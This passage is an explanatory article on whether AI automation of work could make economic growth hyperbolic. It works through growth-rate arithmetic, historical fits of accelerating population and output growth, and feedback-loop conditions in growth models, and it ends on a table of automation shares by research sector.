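# Hyperbolic economic growth after AI automation: the transition, the limits of growth models, and forecasting the decade that follows

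## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the inputs to production

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose rate rises with the size of what is growing, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Output per person in rich economies has instead grown at a fairly steady pace of about 2% a year for more than a century. Some economists and AI researchers think this could change if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots came to do most economic work. The machines would produce output, part of that output would pay for more and better machines, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Others expect the slow or scarce parts of the economy to keep growth within a few percentage points of its historical pace for decades. Both sides use terms from growth economics, most of which are simple.

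### Output, growth rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a year, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted separately from the loaf. Gross world product is the same sum for the whole world. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), put it at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026. That is a rise of almost 7% in dollars, but much of it comes from changes in prices and exchange rates, which economists usually remove when they measure growth. With those changes removed, the IMF's October forecast for growth in 2026 was 3.1%, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

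World output grows partly because there are more people and partly because each person produces more. Output per person has grown at a remarkably regular rate in the leading economies. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Growth at that rate for that long multiplies income almost twentyfold. The IMF projects growth of 1.6% per person for the advanced economies in 2026.

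The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so 35 years at 2% and about 23 years at 3%. According to figures from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

People judge growth rates badly because the effect of compounding is hard to see. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. If income multiplies by M over T years, the annual rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%.

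| Annual growth | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 4.6 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 51 times | 2,600 times |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same income by the same date. For example, if growth stays at 2% for five years, it must then average 6.1% a year over the next ten for income to double by year 15, and almost 25% a year for income to rise tenfold. Moll and Imas use this arithmetic to support their view that double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but it is just as useful to someone who expects such growth.

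### One equation for exponential and hyperbolic growth

Write Y for output, Y₀ for output today and g₀ for today's growth rate. One equation covers both kinds of growth:

growth rate = g₀ × (Y/Y₀)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back on its growth. If e is below zero, growth slows as the economy expands. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at g₀ and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy expands, and growth is hyperbolic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study the same law with the quality of AI software in place of output, and their formulas also apply to output. In the hyperbolic case, the first doubling takes (1 − 2^−e)/(e × g₀) years, and output reaches infinity after 1/(e × g₀) years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

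An endless series of doublings can fit into a finite time. If g₀ = 3% and e = 1, each doubling of output doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. The total never exceeds 33.3 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. At e = 0.1, a doubling of output raises the growth rate only from 3% to 3.2%.

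| | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 0.1 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 23.1 years | 22.3 years | 16.7 years |
| Second doubling | 23.1 years | 20.8 years | 8.3 years |
| Third doubling | 23.1 years | 19.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Growth rate reaches 30% | never | year 300 | year 30 |
| Output by then | – | 10 billion times today's | 10 times today's |
| Singularity | never | year 333 | year 33 |

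Hyperbolic growth can be slow for centuries, as the middle column shows. With e = 0.1, growth rises only from 3% to 4.3% over the first century, a change that recessions and wars could easily mask. Output would reach ten billion times today's level by year 300, but something outside the equation would surely have changed the course of growth long before then.

Explosive growth need not be hyperbolic, and assuming that it must be is as common as the reverse mistake. Explosive growth usually means growth in world output of 30% a year or more, the threshold Tom Davidson (2021) used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for Open Philanthropy. An economy that jumped to 30% growth and stayed there would double every 2.6 years and transform the world within a decade, but its growth would still be exponential because each doubling would take the same amount of time.

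Researchers who use these equations don't expect infinite output. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a singularity as physicists do, as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier date, when a force it leaves out becomes dominant. Many exponential curves also turn out to be the first part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, and a hyperbola can likewise fit well for a while and then stop fitting. Li and colleagues describe a famous case from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed without one.

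Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. In Ord's example, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size instead of a power of it. Doubling times still shrink, but each shrinks by a smaller proportion than the one before, and their sum grows without limit. Shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity, even in a mathematical model.

### Capital, labour and ideas

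Growth economists look for the source of a positive e in the inputs to production. In a bakery, the ovens and building are capital, the bakers are labour, and the recipes are technology, or ideas. While one baker's loaves fill an oven, another baker cannot use it, and no baker can work in two towns at once, but any number of bakeries can follow the same recipe at the same time without using it up. Davidson's example of such an idea is the design of a solar panel, and Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, adds the Python programming language and the chain rule in calculus.

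If a lone baker adds ovens and nothing else, the second oven helps a good deal, the third helps somewhat, and the tenth sits unused because the baker is already busy with the others. Economists call this diminishing returns. It explains why, in the standard models, investment in machines cannot sustain growth by itself.

If a bakery's owner opens a second one with the same number of ovens and bakers and the same recipes, the output of bread doubles. The owner does not need to invent the recipes again, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output. This is called constant returns to scale. If someone also finds a method that doubles the bread from each kitchen, the two kitchens together produce four times what one did before. Doubling every input, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output. This is called increasing returns to scale, and it is the source of the acceleration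 in most models of hyperbolic growth.

How much a shortage of one input limits production depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers change the ratio in which they use two things when the relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because a baker can swap one for the other. Flour and yeast have a very low one because extra flour does not make up for a lack of yeast. When the elasticity is below one, every input is essential and the scarce one caps output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory of automation, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) put the elasticity between capital and labour today at one or less, which makes machines and workers, on the whole, more like flour and yeast than butter and margarine.

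The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. A bakery that adds $100,000 of value to its ingredients in a year and pays $60,000 of it in wages has a labour share of 60%. Growth models often start from about that figure for the whole economy. In one example, Trammell and Korinek assign 33% of income to capital and 5% to land, which leaves 62% for labour. But according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the official US measure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. A forecaster who takes 60% from a textbook should at least check how much the forecast changes at 53%.

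### Why labour is the exception

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital qualifies because a society can put part of this year's output into next year's machines. Technology also qualifies, since a richer society can pay for more research.

Labour once grew with output too. While food was scarce, higher output fed more people, who produced more output and had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this to around 1880, when families in the industrial countries began to have fewer children even as they grew richer. Since then, extra output has made people better off and better educated but has not increased their number. Schooling improves labour, but in the standard models it too runs into diminishing returns. Because capital accumulates without a matching rise in the number of workers, growth has to come mostly from ideas that make each worker more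 productive.

Machines that could do the workers' jobs would change this, because a society can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case, in which machines substitute perfectly for people. Growth then depends on how many machines each machine can build in a year. Suppose 100 machines produce output worth 50 new machines each year. Society puts 80% of this output into new machines, which gives 40, and 10 old ones wear out. The stock goes from 100 to 130, then to 169, and keeps growing exponentially at 30% a year. This explosive growth requires no new inventions, and a shortage of workers doesn't slow it down.

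If the technology also improves, so that each machine produces 10% more every year, the stock grows by 30% in the first year, 34% in the second and 38% in the third. Growth accelerates but, as in Ord's example, there is no singularity, because the technology improves at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If the machines also do the research, a larger economy improves its technology faster, and all the main inputs grow with output. With increasing returns, output then rises by a larger proportion than the inputs do. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, derives accelerating growth from full automation of labour in this way. Whether growth accelerates in a given model depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

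Even Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory confines growth to single digits, and that automation can remove labour as a bottleneck. They question how quickly and completely it would do so in practice.

### What "most economic work" could mean

Under full automation, machines can do every task in production, including research, more cheaply than people. That definition is fairly clear, but "AI performs most economic work" is much vaguer, and forecasters who agree on the phrase may mean quite different things by it.

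Imagine an accounting office whose work divides into ten tasks. AI takes over seven of them, such as data entry and the matching of invoices. Those seven took up 40% of the staff's hours, because visiting clients and settling disputed items takes longer. They made up only 25% of the wage bill, because junior staff did them. AI now performs 70% of the work by tasks, 40% by hours and 25% by cost. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is a plausible one wherever the easy tasks go first.)

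Cost is the most useful of these for a first estimate of the gain. If wages are 60% of the office's value added and AI takes over a quarter of the wage bill, the direct saving cannot exceed 15% of value added, however many tasks are involved. The same reasoning applies to whole economies. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, notes that software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only modestly to output. The post also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, or about 1.2% a year over 15 years.

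In the extreme scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Their working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. AI does a smaller share of cognitive work in this scenario than in the 19% calculation, yet the effect is far larger. The share of work AI does is therefore not enough to determine the growth rate. A forecaster also has to estimate how far output can expand around the work that people still do.

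The words "today's cognitive work" matter too, because economies invent new tasks as old ones become cheap. AI could do most of the work of 2026 and still do less than half of the work of 2040. AI's share also depends on whether work is measured by volume or by cost. Machines already do nearly all of the world's arithmetic by volume, but arithmetic has become so cheap that it accounts for very little spending. A usable forecast therefore has to state the unit (tasks, hours or cost), the year whose work and prices it counts, and whether it includes physical work such as baking, which would remain even if AI did every desk job.

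## Weighing the historical record of accelerating growth

The oldest statistical case for hyperbolic growth is the 1960 study of world population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. The three, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates from the time of Christ to 1958. In the journal *Science* they showed that one formula fitted these estimates with a typical error of about 7%:

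population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The power is so close to one that the formula is almost exactly the e = 1 case of the growth equation above.

The formula did well at first. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. The population stayed slightly above the formula's figures for those three decades, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled an article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the formula gives 26.6 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion.

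The demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer, had broken the pattern. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites United Nations figures showing that the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had halved by 2019. The curve had fitted two thousand years of data and then thirty more years that its makers had not seen, but thirty years after that it was wrong by a factor of more than three.

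### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 formula had no economic mechanism. Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions, which everyone can use. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, so population grows until income per person falls back to the level that keeps population constant. If land's share of output is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The population growth rate is therefore proportional to the rate of technological progress, which is proportional to the size of the population, so population grows hyperbolically.

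Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each extra billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in the growth rate. The table below applies that slope to the average population of each period. The population figures are Kremer's, except the one for 2020.

| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
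|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.32% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
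| 1990–2020 | 5,333 to 7,800 | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The line fits the broad rise in growth, from thousandths of a percent to about 2%, but it fits the middle of the record much less well. Population rose more than eightfold between 1000 BC and AD 1500, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold too, but the table shows no upward trend over those 2,500 years. These errors hardly affect the 92% because they are tiny compared with twentieth-century growth. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, on the grounds that random shocks average out over them, the figure fell to 62%.

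Kremer also offers evidence that does not depend on a trend over time. After the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of technology ranking in the same order as land area by chance at 1 in 120.

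Kremer's model fits the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer has to make the effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as in the regression. Even then, the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. The regions also differed in land quality, and five cases are too few to separate its effect from that of population size. The comparison is decent evidence that population once sped up progress, but it can't reliably measure the size of the effect.

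A fuller version of Kremer's model also explains why the feedback ended. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. At high incomes families have fewer children, because parents with higher wages give up more income when they take time to raise children, and they spend more on each child's education. Davidson uses this change to reconcile ten thousand years of acceleration with 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that if new ideas become harder to find, a growing population is necessary just to keep growth steady, which would explain why growth has not accelerated since 1880.

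If this explanation is right, past acceleration is a guide to the future only if machines take over the role population growth once had.

### Smooth acceleration or separate eras

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models two million years of world output as a few eras, each growing exponentially at its own rate, rather than as a hyperbola. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial era is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years. A simpler version, which adds exponential curves together, splits the industrial era into a stage when output doubles every 58 years and a later one when it doubles every 15.

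Hanson then assumed that growth would speed up in the next era by as much as it had in an earlier one. The preferred version gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and the simpler one gives anything from under three weeks to four years. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" doubling times measured in days.

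The extrapolation is very sensitive to its starting point. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years, expects growth to speed up 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Only the 6.3-year doubling time produces the shorter range.

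That figure has not held up well. Hanson's preferred version has the industrial era overtaking the farming era in 2020, when growth should be about halfway between their two rates, or roughly 5.5% a year. World output is growing at about 3%. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used a series by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong (1998), which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800 for improvements in goods that ordinary statistics miss. Even with that adjustment, growth is well below the predicted rate. The simpler version has been more accurate. Using data only up to 1900, it forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual rise was 37-fold.

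Roodman returned to the smooth curve, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and added random shocks that affect all later growth. An epidemic, for example, can delay an invention by centuries. Fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives an exponent of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Half of the simulated futures reach a singularity by 2047.

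The model fits recent history badly in two periods. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier data implied, and since 1960 output has come in lower and lower within the model's predicted range. By a rough calculation, a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth was below 4%. Putting the 3.1% forecast for 2026 into the formula from the previous section, 1/(e × g₀), moves the singularity to about 2085. Open Philanthropy notes in its plain-language account of this work that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. This one may too, but forecasting from the smooth curve means treating sixty years of falling behind it as a temporary deviation.

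Hanson reports that separate eras fit better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 10%. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the four-era version has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that neither pattern deserves much confidence. Growth before industry may have been irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed, and a regression like Kremer's may show little more than that growth was slow for a long time and then became fast. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly criticized the case e = 1, while any exponent above zero leads to a singularity. He granted, though, that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. The flat stretch between 1000 BC and AD 1500 in the table above supports Garfinkel on this point.

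Growth that comes in separate eras could still lead to a singularity. If every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, and each doubles a hundred times faster than the last, all future eras together take barely longer than the next one. Separate eras differ from a smooth curve mainly in how much warning there would be. On a smooth curve, the growth rate should already be rising, and it is not. With separate eras, it can stay level until the next one begins, so the steady growth of recent decades is only weak evidence against a jump. But the case for such jumps rests on two examples, farming and industry.

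### How much of the data is reconstruction

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history for most of the last 12,000 years. Angus Maddison, whose estimates are the main source for most long-run output series, also drew heavily on the atlas for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Agreement between Kremer, Hanson and Roodman is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

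Roodman puts the margin of error for world population at 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 and 25% in 1700. Output is harder to estimate because it also requires income per person, which these societies did not record. Roodman assumes $400 a year in 10,000 BC, uses Maddison's estimates for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in Roodman's series, although historians think the Black Death raised it in Europe. DeLong applied the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to the distant past. This method produces a rise in income per person of more than a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimates a fall. A curve fitted to Roodman's or DeLong's series partly recovers the rule used to fill the gaps.

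Roodman checked how much this matters by moving all the figures to the edges of their error margins, with the oldest moving most. The median date shifted only to 2043 or 2050. This is somewhat reassuring about the ancient data, but it also suggests that the last few centuries, which contain nearly all of the growth, largely determine the date. The choice of data matters more. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC and using annual data after 1950 gives a median of 2060. DeLong's series, which stops in 2000, gives 2022, and world population on its own gives 2175. The model fits income per person so badly that the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

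Even so, simple arithmetic shows that growth has accelerated, however bad the data are. If world population had always grown at 1% a year, there would have been two people alive about 2,200 years ago, when Rome was fighting Carthage. The economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar argument about income, which he takes from the economist Lant Pritchett. Suppose a person earns $50,000 today. If incomes had always grown at 2% a year, that person's counterpart four centuries ago would have lived on $18 a year and starved. Both population and income must therefore once have grown far more slowly.

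### Does a rise from 0.3% to 3% make 30% plausible?

The most important dispute for forecasts of explosive growth is over how to extrapolate this acceleration. Davidson reasoned that growth in world output had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3%, so a further tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. In a review of Davidson's study, Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. With any of these starting figures, the increase is about three percentage points. Going from 3% to 30% would be an increase of 27 points, far larger than any in the historical record.

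Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument but replied with the example of an imaginary economist in 1600. Growth had by then risen from perhaps 0.03% to 0.3%. An economist who considered only absolute differences between growth rates would have wrongly dismissed growth of 3% as absurd. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that nobody could justify an arbitrarily large increase by choosing a starting rate near zero.

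Jones was also considering sustained 30% growth. Twenty-five years of it would multiply income about 700 times, while US income today is only about 100 times the minimum for survival. Davidson answered that most early progress went into feeding more people instead of making them richer, and that ten years of 30% growth would require roughly as much progress as the past century brought. Jones accepted that a limited period of such growth, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Their views moved closer, but Jones still thought explosive growth very unlikely, mostly because of bottlenecks, an issue the long-run record cannot settle.

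Extrapolating from the differences between past growth rates would have misled a forecaster in 1600, and extrapolating from their ratios can justify almost any future rate. History gives us no good way to choose between the two methods, so it supports the claim that growth could speed up again much more strongly than it supports any particular new rate.

### A starting probability, without a date

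A forecaster still needs a starting probability before looking at the evidence on AI. One approach, which Davidson calls the ignorance perspective, is to argue that growth has sped up greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so there is some chance it will again.

Past jumps in the growth rate give a rough estimate of the chance of another by 2100, but the estimate depends on whether we count time in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 1%, which is probably too low because the eras have been getting shorter. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. Two jumps in 26 doublings imply a chance of about 8% per doubling. At 3% growth, world output will double about three times by 2100, which gives a chance of a little over 20%.

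A jump would not necessarily reach 30% growth, since another rise of three percentage points would take growth only to 6%. Allowing for that, 10% is a fair starting probability for explosive growth this century, and anything between 1% and 20% is defensible. This is a rule of thumb based on two events and does not come from any of the studies above. A much higher probability would require evidence that machines can restore the feedback that the demographic transition ended.

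The historical record should have almost no influence on the forecast date. Depending on the series and the years included, fitted hyperbolas have put the singularity in 2004, 2022, 2026, 2047, 2060 and 2175, and three of those years have already arrived without one. Hanson's test on data up to 1900 had a similar weakness. Its preferred version estimated the industrial growth rate almost correctly but put the transition forty years later than the full data did. It is safer to spread the starting probability across the century and favour a particular decade only on evidence about what machines can do and how fast people can build them.

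## Checking whether a growth model produces hyperbolic growth

Machines can take over the role that population growth had before the demographic transition only if the feedback through them is strong enough. In any given growth model, a reader can check this with a short calculation. As Davidson explains, growth accelerates when the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw growth models as diagrams of arrows and give a rule for reading them. The procedure has five steps:

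1. List the inputs to production and, if the model includes research, the inputs to research.
2. Mark the inputs that are accumulable.
3. Trace every loop by which more of an accumulable input leads to still more of it.
4. Multiply the strengths of the links along each loop, then add the loops together.
5. Compare the total with one.

The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If 1% more machines yield 0.3% more output, the link has a strength of 0.3. When the loops add up to less than one, each round of growth leads to a smaller round, and growth fades unless something outside the loops keeps pushing it. A total of exactly one gives exponential growth, and a total above one gives hyperbolic growth. (With several accumulable inputs, the general test uses a quantity from matrix algebra, the dominant eigenvalue, but in the models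 below it comes down to a simple sum.)

Many models have too few accumulable inputs to be worth testing. Davidson looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that they all took population from outside the model, and most also assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate. A model with both assumptions can't produce hyperbolic growth through research, whatever AI does, so its forecast of steady growth isn't evidence against hyperbolic growth.

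### Machines with a fixed workforce

In an invented example, an economy has capital worth 200 and produces 100 a year. It invests 24% of its output, or 24, and 6% of its capital, or 12, wears out each year, so its capital grows by 6%. If each 1% increase in capital raises output by about a third of a percent, doubling capital to 400 raises output only to 126. Investment is then 30, but 24 wears out, so capital grows by only 1.6%. Once capital reaches 566 and output 141, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops. Investing a larger share of output would raise the level at which growth stops, but wouldn't prevent it from stopping.

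Improving technology can keep such an economy growing. If technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on the economy, long-run growth equals that rate divided by one minus the total of the loops. For example, if technology improves by 1.3% a year and the loops total one third, the economy grows by 1.3 ÷ 0.67, or about 2% a year, which is roughly the historical pace in rich countries.

Economists disagree about what has kept technology improving steadily. In semi-endogenous growth models, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and progress continues only because the number of researchers keeps growing. Davidson gives this explanation of the past century's progress a probability of about 75%, partly because the main alternatives depend on a coincidence. For research to sustain exponential growth without more researchers, the strengths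 of the feedback loops must add up to exactly one. If the total were slightly higher, output would grow toward infinity, and if it were slightly lower, growth would fade.

Pietro Peretto proposed a way around this problem in 2020. In Peretto's model, new firms enter the market just fast enough to keep growth constant by spreading research spending more thinly. But the model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity.

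If semi-endogenous models are right, growth should slow this century as population growth slows. They also allow a large acceleration, because in these models a shortage of researchers holds back growth, and machines might relieve it.

### Full automation with fixed technology

If machines can do every task in production, doubling the machines doubles output. Output is then a constant, A, multiplied by the capital stock, K, so economists call this the AK model. The loop from capital to output and back has a strength of exactly one because returns to scale are constant.

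The growth rate is s × A − d, where s is the share of output that society invests, A is the number of machines each machine can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out. In the earlier example of 100 machines, this was 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 30% a year. Growth jumps to a new rate when automation is complete and then stays there.

Trammell and Korinek show that an economy can reach this stage even if robots don't suddenly become cheap. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount to build, and at first that is far more than a worker costs. As technology and capital raise wages, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker. Rapid progress in AI would make this happen sooner, but slower progress only delays it, provided such a robot is possible at all.

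Land and natural resources pull the total slightly below one, because society can't build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to land and resources at no more than 5%. At 5%, the total is 0.95. Growth from capital alone would then fade, but the same 1.3% annual improvement in technology would give long-run growth of 1.3 ÷ 0.05, or 26% a year. Full automation would have raised growth from 2% to 26% without making it hyperbolic, so comparing the total with one shows the shape of the growth curve but not how fast the economy grows.

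Land's 5% share of income could also change. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share rises as machines multiply, and land eventually stops growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect growth to reach this limit in the foreseeable future. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

### Technology that improves with output

For hyperbolic growth, technology has to improve faster as the economy expands, and not just at a fixed rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how strong this response has to be. In Trammell and Korinek's notation, their condition is:

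ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

Here α is the strength of the link from capital to output, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the strength of the link from capital to the pace of research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A little rearranging turns the condition into a sum of loops:

α + ξ/β > 1

To see why, imagine that the capital stock doubles. Output rises directly by α of a doubling. The extra capital also does more research, which eventually raises technology by ξ/β of a doubling and output by the same amount. If the two effects add up to more than one doubling, output more than doubles while capital has only doubled. Investment rises with output, so capital grows faster in the next round.

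When machines do all the research, ξ/β equals the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this number is about one third for the US economy as a whole. With that value, the condition gives four cases.

| What machines do | Production loop | Research loop | Total | Growth without more people |
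|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of production, as today | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | Fades |
| A third of production, all research | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Fades |
| All production, no research | 1 | 0 | 1 | Exponential (AK) |
| All production, all research | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | Hyperbolic |

Automating all research is not enough to produce hyperbolic growth while people still do most production. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this case, automated research raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But once machines do all production, any positive return to research takes the total above one. Including land raises the required return only to about 0.05.

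Even so, research automation could cause a temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity has been doubling every ten months. If the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production, the burst would lead to permanently faster growth.

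The estimate of one third may also be too low for AI. As more people have gone into research, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Adding copies of the best AI model would not lower average ability. According to a 2024 study that Trammell and Korinek cite, correcting for the decline in ability raises the return to about three fifths, which brings the total in the second row of the table to 0.93.

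Davidson applied this kind of reasoning to a wide range of standard growth models. Most of them gave explosive growth if one also assumes that machines can replace workers very effectively. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

### A condition with four sectors

An average return for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into software, hardware and everything else. Progress in each field makes research in the others more productive. With their estimates of the returns, growth is hyperbolic if

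1 × f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) + 0.53 × f(other research) + f(production) > 1

where f is the share of a sector's tasks that machines do.

Following one doubling of machine labour through the economy shows why the formula makes sense. Machine labour is the number of machines multiplied by their chip quality and software efficiency. Suppose machines do a tenth of the tasks in every sector. When machine labour doubles, effort in software research rises by a tenth of a doubling. Each doubling of effort doubles software efficiency once, so software efficiency also rises by a tenth of a doubling. In hardware, each doubling of effort doubles chip quality five times, so the same extra effort raises chip quality by half a doubling.

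Other research adds 0.053 of a doubling to output and production adds 0.1, and the extra output pays for more machines. More machines, better chips and better software multiply together, so their contributions in doublings add up, to a total of about 0.75. The first doubling of machine labour therefore leads to only three quarters of another, and the process fades.

The table gives the sums for three other cases, along with automation of production alone, which reproduces the AK result.

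| Share of tasks that machines do | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 100% of software research only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 100% of production only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

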